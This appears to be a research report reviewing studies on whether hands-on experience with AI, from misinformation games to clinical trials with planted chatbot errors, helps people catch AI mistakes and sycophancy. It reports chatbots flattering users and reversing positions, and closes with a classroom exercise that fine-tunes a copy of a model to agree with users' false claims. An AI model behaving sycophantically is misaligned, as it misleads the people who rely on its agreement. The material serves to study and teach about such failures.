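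Even so, hands-on methods should be compared with the message, which takes less than a minute to read and costs almost nothing to show. Teaching people to instruct a chatbot to persuade, and then having them watch which facts it selects, might take half an hour. To justify the extra time, the lesson would have to reduce manipulation by more than half, have a longer-lasting effect than the message, or leave people more open to accurate arguments. *Train Yourself as an LLM*, in which people role-play a model's training, is the closest thing to a test of whether hands-on learning helps people resist persuasion.

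### Playing the manipulator

Researchers studying online misinformation have tested for longer than those studying chatbots whether people can learn about manipulation by practicing it. Their best-known tool is Bad News, a game that University of Cambridge researchers developed with the Dutch media company DROG. According to the review *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), players become a "fake news tycoon" who tries to gather as many followers as possible while staying credible. Games of this kind also introduce common signs of misinformation, including emotionally manipulative language, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks.

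The early results looked promising. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (2026), a review of the games and their trials, describes a 2019 field experiment with 95 Dutch high-school students. Those who played a related game rated fake articles about refugees significantly less reliable than the control group did. They also rated the articles less persuasive, but that difference wasn't significant. In a 2020 experiment, 196 people played either Bad News or Tetris. The Bad News players became better than the Tetris players at spotting misinformation techniques, and also grew more confident in their judgments.

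Lower ratings for fake news don't prove better judgment, though. Suppose a player's average reliability rating on a seven-point scale falls from 3 to 2 for fake items and from 5 to 4 for true ones. A study of only the fake items would show an improvement, but the gap between true and fake items is still two points.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham made this objection after reanalysing five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. They plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff on the rating scale. The area under this curve is the probability that a person will rate a randomly chosen fake item as less reliable than a randomly chosen true one, so it measures discrimination regardless of how suspicious the person is. Where the studies used comparable true and fake items, the games made players more likely to call any item false (a lower c) but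 no better at telling fake items from true ones (an unchanged d′).

The games' developers dispute this conclusion. Sander van der Linden, who helped create Bad News, worked with Simchon and others on a signal detection meta-analysis of a much larger set of experiments on inoculation games and videos. They found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. The two findings are compatible if the gain is small, because pooling many experiments can reveal an improvement that five studies miss. But an average improvement doesn't guarantee that a particular game improves discrimination, and van der Linden had a stake in the result.

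Some researchers treat greater scepticism as a benefit, which is part of the difficulty. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* describes a study in which 47 primary-school children became more sceptical of online information after playing a game, and reports this as a gain. It also describes a comparison of a game, a quiz and a control condition with 210 South Koreans in their twenties, in which discernment improved but scepticism didn't rise. Judged by d′ and c, the South Korean result is better.

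### Active and passive versions

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues followed more than 11,000 people across five experiments. Texts and videos could remain effective for a month, while the effect of a game appeared to fade faster. Inoculation theory gives some reason to expect the opposite, that playing a manipulator would protect people better than reading about one, because the player has to work out why a trick succeeds and should therefore remember it better.

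This result undercuts the assumption that people remember a lesson longer because they took part in it. It doesn't show that activity itself is a disadvantage, because a game and a text also differ in what they teach, and a text can state the main point more plainly than a game that leaves players to infer it. Komissarov gives a duration of 13 days for inoculation without a booster, while Maertens and colleagues found a month for texts and videos, so the duration probably depends on the material and the test.

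Neither figure comes from people dealing with chatbots' failures. The games teach people to recognise tricks in headlines and posts from strangers. When a chatbot flatters its user, the evidence of manipulation may instead be spread over a conversation that the user helped to write.

In Maertens and colleagues' experiments, reminders that refreshed people's memory restored some of the lost protection. Regular tinkerers might therefore keep more protection than people who take a single lesson, because each session could serve as a reminder. The sessions would help only if tinkerers kept meeting failures and recognising them. In Bo and colleagues' study, 17 of the 24 students didn't recognise the sycophancy even after using the two chatbots one after the other.

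## Trained professionals given faulty AI advice

Many people in the classroom trials couldn't work out the right answer themselves, which limited how much any lesson could help them. Professionals can often work out the answer on their own. If practice with AI protects anyone from its errors, it should protect people who know the subject and have used AI for many hours.

### Twenty hours of training and three planted errors

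*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Their training had to include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content, according to the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences). Such practice is close to tinkering, though the doctors may not have deliberately provoked errors.

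In Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got correct recommendations for every case. The other half got recommendations with planted errors in three cases, which the researchers meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their top diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

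| | Correct advice in all six cases | Errors planted in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (overall score) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the overall score on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the fall among those who did would be closer to 40 points.

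The trial can't show whether the training helped, because both groups had taken it. The 14-point difference measures how much faulty advice still lowered trained doctors' scores. Untrained doctors might have lost more points, or fewer if the course made doctors more willing to consult the chatbot.

It is also unclear how much of the loss came from being misled. A doctor who spotted all three errors and rejected the advice would still have had to solve those cases alone, while doctors in the other group were given correct answers. Comparison with a group working without an aid settled this question in the spacecraft simulation, but Qazi and colleagues had no such group.

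### What correct advice is worth

The same team's earlier trial gives a rough idea of how well such doctors do without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors with similar training, half of them using a language model, diagnosed up to six cases each. The doctors without the model could still use resources such as PubMed, or Google with its AI summaries turned off, according to Lahore University of Management Sciences' *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about the same time per case.

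That 27.5-point benefit nearly equals the estimated 28-point loss on the faulty cases, so the bad advice may have left doctors about where they would have been without AI, rather than worse off. The comparison is loose, because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, and doctors given correct advice in the later trial did much better than doctors using the model in the earlier one. But it is a reason not to attribute the whole 14 points to automation bias.

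The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have rejected or failed to obtain some good answers. But LUMS, the university where Qazi works, reports that doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi attributes this to warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed.

An American trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found much less benefit from access to a language model. Its 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. The American doctors therefore achieved about an eighth of the gain the model could offer, whereas the trained doctors in Pakistan achieved about 70%. The 20-hour course may not explain this difference, because the American doctors started from a much higher score and the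 trials differed in country, cases and model version. Even if it does, the course taught doctors to get more from good advice, which is different from catching bad advice.

Rejecting good advice may be the bigger problem in some settings. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which doctors failed to use the AI more often than they relied on it too much.

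In a later trial, trained doctors did better when they were shown which cases were doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9, so training had evidently left room for improvement. But the traffic light helped identify errors, so the gain doesn't mean the doctors themselves had become better at spotting them.

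### Does knowing the subject protect people?

The clearest comparison between levels of expertise comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

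| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right. A hospital that watched its staff work with a mostly reliable system would therefore have trouble telling who could catch the system's errors.

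The professionals' advantage can be smaller. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online saw an AI's suggested label when judging tutoring decisions. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%.

The people who gain most from AI may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues' *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 medical students diagnosed more accurately after using AI and 26 less accurately. Both groups gave AI a higher rating for influence than students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so they knew it had influenced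 them but apparently not whether it had helped.

A doctor's knowledge helps only if the doctor still uses it after reading the AI's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases with and without a language model, and their accuracy was 82.6% with it and 70.8% without. But when physicians had been right on their own and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Whether they kept it depended largely on whether they thought the model's citations supported its answer.

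| | Citations didn't seem to support the answer | Citations seemed to support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted wrong advice after being right alone | 92% | 35% |
| Adopted right advice after being wrong alone | 34% | 77% |

If each rejection counts as a flag, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.0 without apparent support and 0.4 with it, while response bias (c) goes from about −0.9 to 0.6. Supporting citations mainly made physicians more willing to accept the model's recommendations, right or wrong. The figures are rough, because each row covers different decisions and some of the percentages must be based on few cases. They still complicate the usual advice to check a chatbot's sources, because a source can be real and support the chatbot's claim even when the diagnosis is wrong for the patient.

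Routine use of AI can also weaken expertise. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2025 study in which endoscopists became worse at finding bowel growths unaided after working routinely with AI. If so, a doctor could spend years with a model and learn how it tends to behave, yet lose some of the independent judgment needed to contradict it.

### Consultants who learned to prompt

A 2023 experiment compared trained and untrained users of the same model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group staff to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better results.

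The researchers also designed a task to make GPT-4 fail. Participants had to combine financial data with comments from interviews and recommend a course of action to a business. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in his One Useful Thing post *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that they exploited the model's blind spots so that it would give a wrong but convincing answer to a problem people could solve.

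Consultants without AI answered correctly 84.5% of the time. Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) gives 70.6% and 60.0% for the two groups with AI. The 60.0% belongs to the group that received the overview, since MIT Sloan reports a drop of 24 percentage points for that group and 13 for the group with GPT-4 alone. The paper's abstract reports a combined fall of 19%, which matches the difference in percentage points.

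The people who had learned about prompting did worse than those who hadn't, though the gap may be due to chance. If the researchers split the consultants evenly across the two kinds of task and the three conditions, each group had about 126 people, and the data would be consistent with any effect from 22 points worse to 1 point better. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people with AI would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow its recommendation. The prompting overview might have made this worse by making them more confident in the model or in their own prompts, but we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

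Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that people seem to learn these systems best through continued trial and error, but their experiment didn't test this. The only training was a short overview rather than months of probing, and the consultants had no chance to be fooled by one such task before attempting another. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so the way people responded to a convincing wrong answer matters more than the particular task.

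### Law, where the untrained groups are

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. Some had no AI, some could use a language model, and some could use it after about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Students with access but no training did no better than those without AI, while the trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group with access, about a third of a letter grade.

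Most of the gain seems to have come from more students using the model rather than from students using it better, though the estimates are very uncertain. This may also explain the consultants' results. If a short lesson mainly makes people use AI more, it will help on tasks the model does well and hurt on tasks where its answers are wrong, even if people's ability to tell good answers from bad doesn't change.

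A much longer course changed what people asked for. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The largest group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot linked to Pakistani laws and rulings, and nine hours of lectures on using it, with practical assignments. These judges practised research, summarising and drafting with the chatbot, and repeatedly checked its output against the sources. The second group received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course.

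Judges with the targeted training submitted about 212 more prompts to JudgeGPT than judges without access, while those with the general course submitted about 25 more. The targeted group also used a larger share of their prompts to improve or summarise text and a smaller share for open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely and harder to check. They had learned to avoid some errors, which is useful even if they were no better at recognising them.

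Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases, and the rate of appeals didn't rise. That is mildly reassuring about quality, but appeals are a poor way to detect AI errors because losing parties may also miss an invented precedent. Mehmood and colleagues couldn't yet see how often higher courts overturned the judgments. The comparison group also had some training on AI, because the general course covered its limits and biases.

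Lawyers who have been caught out by AI errors might learn to check for them, as Komissarov's theory of inoculation predicts. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the checking could have come first. The survey relied on self-reports, and 71.1% of the students had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

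### The missing untrained group

The doctors' trials included planted errors but trained everyone, while the law trials included less-trained groups but no planted errors. A trial with both planted errors and less-trained groups would randomly assign professionals to a hands-on course, a lecture of the same length or no course, then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong advice. It would need to record each person's conclusion before they saw the advice, and how often they rejected right advice and wrong advice.

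A trial that used Qazi and colleagues' design to compare trained and untrained doctors would also have to be larger than the original, which had 44 doctors. If training halved the 14-point loss and scores varied as much as in the original, researchers would need about 240 doctors for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They could avoid denying anyone the course by testing half of the doctors before they took it and half afterwards.

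## Frequent users compared with occasional users

Trials last a few hours or weeks, but some people have used chatbots almost daily for years. Several research groups have therefore compared people who already differ in how much they use AI or know about it. However, the researchers didn't choose who got more experience.

### Who becomes a frequent user

Comparing frequent users with occasional users creates a selection problem, because the people who use AI most may have been better at spotting errors before they started. Suppose careful people catch 70% of a chatbot's errors, careless people catch 40%, and using AI changes neither figure. If 80% of frequent users are careful but only 30% of occasional users are, frequent users will catch 64% of errors and occasional users 49%. A researcher would find a 15-point advantage for frequent users, even though none of it came from practice.

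Selection can also hide a real benefit. People who struggle with a subject have more reason to ask a chatbot about it, so frequent users may include many who can't check the answers. People who notice a bad error early may also stop using chatbots, while those who miss it become frequent users. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but adjusting for curiosity or a habit of reading closely is much harder.

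"Experience" also means different things in different studies. It can mean editing a model's prose every day, knowing how to program, or just having heard about AI from friends.

### Recognising a machine's prose

The largest advantage for frequent users appears in a study of detecting AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a language model wrote each one. Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. The other four didn't use them at all, or used them only for other things.

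All nine read a first batch of 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. In the table, a flag means calling an article AI-written, and the d′ figures are rough calculations from the group averages.

| | Frequent users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles identified | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | 4.0% | 51.7% |
| d′ | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

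The occasional users' accuracy was close to chance, but they felt nearly as confident as the frequent users. The five frequent users then read 300 articles in total, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or otherwise disguised. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300.

Selection could explain part of this. The researchers began with five people, one of whom scored almost perfectly and edited AI text every day. They then hired four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. Their results are a fair test of whether the background predicts the skill, but not of whether using AI produced it. People who edit and write for a living probably read more closely than most, whether or not they use AI.

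The frequent users knew things that seem hard to learn without exposure. They mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8% and originality in 23.7%. They recognised words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas the others treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The others also expected people to write more grammatically than models, but the reverse was true. One frequent user noticed that models favour certain names. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

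None of these clues shows whether an article is true. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate factual accuracy, because the readers hardly seemed to use it as a clue.

Everyday use might teach people to recognise AI prose but not AI errors. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph knows that a machine wrote it, so each request gives them a correctly labelled example of AI prose. This is what Hogarth calls a "kind" learning environment. Errors are harder to learn from because the chatbot's false statements aren't labelled as false.

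It is unclear whether people can still recognise the prose of current models, since the newest model in the study was OpenAI's o1-pro, from 2024. Four of the five frequent users identified at least 90% of its articles, although none had encountered a model like it before. The fifth took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and identified only 16.7%. This person identified none of the articles when the researchers instructed o1-pro to avoid the clues that the readers were known to use.

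*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell from a single text whether a human or an AI had supplied the ideas, and which had written the prose. GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time, about the same as guessing, while current frontier models got both right 91% of the time. AI prose apparently still contains recognisable signs, though people may not be able to see them.

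### Familiarity with AI and willingness to take its advice

Studies of AI advice come closer to measuring error detection, although many record only whether people follow the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether aircraft in partly hidden pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

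The researchers measured three kinds of AI background: familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (answering two quiz questions), and experience (programming and using AI applications). The table shows the estimated chance that a person changed their answer after advice from the AI system.

| Kind of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
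| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. On their account, complete novices distrust AI, beginners know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits, and the most knowledgeable rely on it about as much as they should.

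The figures support the first two parts of this account better than the third. They include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a fall from 25% to 16% could mean better judgment or just more suspicion. Also, only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both quiz questions correctly.

Another result does suggest that people with more background had better judgment. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a wrong answer rose from about half at the lowest level of background to nearly 70% at the highest. The other changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If people had changed their answers regardless of the quality of the advice, the share of corrections would have had no obvious reason to rise.

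*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, distinguished more fully between responses to good and bad advice. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of their trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. They rejected right advice in 44.4% of their trials, compared with 45.1% for the public.

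The cadets therefore followed less bad advice without rejecting more good advice, which is consistent with a higher d′. They also knew more about AI and had more experience with it. But in the trials with wrong advice, AI background didn't significantly predict whether people followed the advice once the analysis controlled for being a cadet. Something else about the cadets seems to matter, perhaps their military training or the kind of person West Point admits. The timing may matter too, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

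In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), clinicians familiar with AI rejected almost all of its advice. The 220 participants, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for 17 fictional patients. For 12 of these patients, they saw a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Two-thirds of the recommendations were the experts' top choice, and the rest were poor choices.

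Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar". More familiar clinicians tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.129) but slightly less accurate in their choices (−0.188). They also rated the recommendations as more helpful, even though they followed them less often.

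This looks like under-reliance, but the 5% is suspiciously low. The recommended drug was usually the best one, so a clinician who ignored the advice and chose well would often have picked it anyway. Choosing at random among the 24 drugs that the experts scored would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and gave each a $20 gift card, and a fifth of them claimed extreme familiarity with machine learning in 2019. Some may have answered carelessly, which would explain both the high self-ratings and the poor choices. The correlations would then be weak evidence about the effect of experience with AI.

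### Overconfidence among people who know about AI

People can be good at using AI and still misjudge how well they are doing. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the US law school entrance test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. Participants scored about 13 on average, three points more than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

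In that earlier study, weaker performers overestimated themselves most, which is the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern. With ChatGPT, the pattern disappeared, and people overestimated themselves whether they did well or badly. Results were similar in a second study of 452 people, which had its own group without AI and paid people for judging their scores accurately.

Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but less accurate about their own performance. "Higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence," says Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The comparison concerns participants' estimates of their own scores, so it doesn't show that those with more technical knowledge missed more of ChatGPT's errors. But a person who wrongly believes an answer is right sees no reason to check it.

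The link between AI literacy and overconfidence may also be partly an artefact. The researchers measured literacy by asking people to rate their own knowledge and skills, and people who rate themselves generously will tend to overestimate both their literacy and their test score. The French workshop also showed that such self-ratings can be a poor guide to behaviour.

Using AI doesn't always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final six-question test after working with or without an AI assistant. On average, every group underestimated its score, and prediction errors didn't differ significantly between groups.

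Aalto University reports that most people in the ChatGPT studies rarely sent more than one prompt per problem. Many copied in the question, which the researchers had made easy with a copy button, and accepted the answer. Welsch suggests that sending several prompts might help people judge their performance. This is plausible, but depends on what they ask. Kelly and colleagues found that the best current models mostly repeat their mistakes, so a user who just asks again may become more confident in a wrong answer.

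### What careful users do differently

Researchers can also observe how people work instead of asking how experienced they are. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and copying of 77 people, mostly students at two universities. Participants used a chatbot to rank items for surviving an emergency, summarise an article and plan a trip.

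The researchers planted believable false information in the chatbot's answers. People could catch it with common sense in the first task, by reading the article in the second and by searching the web in the third. The researchers measured over-reliance on the chatbot by how much of the false information ended up in a person's final answers. They then looked for patterns in the logs.

| Point in the task | People who over-relied less | People who over-relied more |
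|---|---|---|
| At the start | Read the task carefully | Skipped most of the reading |
| When using an answer | Edited particular passages after pasting them | Repeatedly copied whole sections and edited little |
| After getting an answer | Checked it, then worked more independently | Kept going back to the chatbot's answer |
| When in doubt | | Asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the false information |

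The last row is the most relevant to tinkering. Some people hesitated over a false answer and questioned the chatbot about it, as many lessons on AI recommend, but still used the answer. Follow-up questions were a sign of progress in the French workshop, but here they failed because people took the chatbot's reply as confirmation. A follow-up question helps only if the reply gives the person something to check outside the conversation.

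These patterns don't show that careful reading prevents over-reliance. Knowing more about a subject might have led people to read more confidently, edit more and catch more errors. The measure also counts only false information that people accepted, not true information that they rejected. And the study's time limits made it hard to finish without the chatbot, so some people may have copied text that they would normally have checked.

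### After meeting a hallucination

Frequent users are more likely to have encountered hallucinations, so what they learn from them matters. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Most used language models daily or weekly. Of the 187 who used them at all, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure.

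About half (49%) said their trust hadn't changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. But some people in the last group seem to have lost trust during the survey itself, which showed everyone an example of a hallucination. One wrote that the example made them doubt every answer they had ever received.

Most people who had noticed hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Some described answers that contradicted each other or common sense. Such errors are the easiest to notice. A survey can't count the believable ones that people missed, so the 18% who reported no hallucinations may include some who saw them without noticing.

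Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation rather than distrust everything. For example, 11% said they trusted a model less for important matters such as work or study. One person trusted it fully when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Checking more when more is at stake is sensible, but it is different from knowing which answers are likely to be wrong, because a question's importance doesn't make the model less accurate.

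### How forum users test for flattery

Some people look for failures without being asked to. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT detected sycophancy. They searched for words related to sycophancy, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, and read through the discussions.

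Many users just noticed stock phrases, such as praise for a "beautiful" question. Others ran tests that fit this report's definition of tinkering:

- Someone who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed business ideas they knew to be weak, and found that it supported them anyway.
- Some users pretended to be a different person to see whether the chatbot's opinion changed.
- Some gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and found that those chatbots criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Others compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT.
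- Some asked the same thing in different ways and noticed the chatbot reversing its position to suit the wording.

These methods give users something to compare an answer with, which an ordinary conversation lacks. Half of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment missed the difference between two chatbots, but the forum users compared answers to the same question, which makes a difference much easier to see.

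But nobody measured whether the forum users were right, and each test can mislead. A chatbot that praises a weak idea might be flattering the user, or it might be bad at judging businesses. To tell these apart, the tester would need to present the same idea as somebody else's. If two chatbots disagree about a plan, one may be too harsh. Chatbots also vary their answers at random, so a tester should repeat a question in the same words before attributing a reversal to new wording. The researchers' examples don't show how many users took such precautions.

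The forum is also an extreme case of the selection problem. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed something that bothers them, and users taken in by a chatbot's flattery have little reason to complain. Noshin and colleagues can therefore show which tests people invent, but not how common those tests are or how well they work.

Not everyone who recognised sycophancy wanted to avoid it. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or loneliness sought affirming answers. Others wrote prompts that gave the chatbot a more critical persona, which may have led them to rely on it too little instead of too much.

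### Four weeks of help with fake news

Following the same people over time avoids part of the selection problem, because each person serves as their own comparison. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people recruited online. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. About half were real and half were AI-generated fakes.

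There were three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one, participants judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer. They judged the same items again after the discussion, and finally judged new ones without help.

The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from fakes that people took for real. Based on the estimated trend, accuracy on fake items fell by about 26 points over the four weeks, while accuracy on real ones did not change significantly. In this report's terms, their hit rate fell while their false-alarm rate stayed about the same, so d′ fell and they became more reluctant to call an item fake.

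The decline may have been temporary. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance (the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues think short-term dependence on the chatbot or tiredness explains part of the larger drop. Boredom could also have contributed, because the study had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks.

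The experiment involved ordinary use rather than tinkering. Before the study, the researchers removed the items that the chatbot had misjudged, so participants rarely had reason to doubt it. They therefore practised accepting good advice, which is useful as long as the advice remains available and good.

How the chatbot helped may have mattered too. People tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own, before each session's help, when the chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46), and worse when it gave away the answer at the start (−0.31). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* takes this as a sign that the way people use AI matters more than whether they use it. The evidence is weak, because the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies and some would correlate with accuracy by chance. The chatbot may also have asked more questions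 of people who were already reasoning well.

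## Learning by training and altering models

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to fine-tune a model, or to work on its weights, and then measured whether they caught more failures. It seems reasonable to expect this kind of tinkering to help most, because it can teach people what produces a model's answers as well as what those answers look like. The nearest studies look at people who read a simple model's weights, trained small models, or acted out the training of a large one.

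### Two copies of one model

A class could see what fine-tuning does in an afternoon, using an open-weight model small enough for a gaming computer. The exercise makes one copy of the model sycophantic and leaves another copy alone:

1. Write a few hundred short exchanges in which a user states a belief and the answer agrees, whether or not the belief is true.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these exchanges.
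3. Write 40 false claims, such as "I'm fairly sure goldfish forget everything after three seconds", and 40 true ones. None of them should appear in the training exchanges.
4. Put every claim to both copies, starting a new conversation each time. Repeat this a few times, because answers vary at random.
5. Count how often each copy agrees.

In the second step, the training software works through the example answers one short piece of text at a time. The model gives each possible next piece a probability, and the software calculates an error, called the loss, from the probability p of the piece that actually comes next:

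loss = −ln(p)

Suppose an example answer begins "You're right", and the model gives "right" a probability of 5% after "You're". The loss is 3.0. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. If the probability rises to 60%, the loss falls to 0.5. The loss is calculated the same way whether or not the user in the example was right.

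The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 95% | 15% |
| Copy fine-tuned to agree | 98% | 80% |

The unchanged copy is about six times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one, so its agreement is decent evidence that a claim is true. The fine-tuned copy is only about 1.2 times as likely, so its agreement is almost no evidence. A learner who tested only false claims would see that the fine-tuned copy agrees too often, but couldn't work out how much evidence its agreement still provides.

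The two copies started out identical, so apart from random variation, the difference must come from the fine-tuning. But the agreeable content might not be the cause, because further training on any set of short answers could make a model less careful. A third copy, fine-tuned on equally short answers that agree only when the user is right, would help test this.

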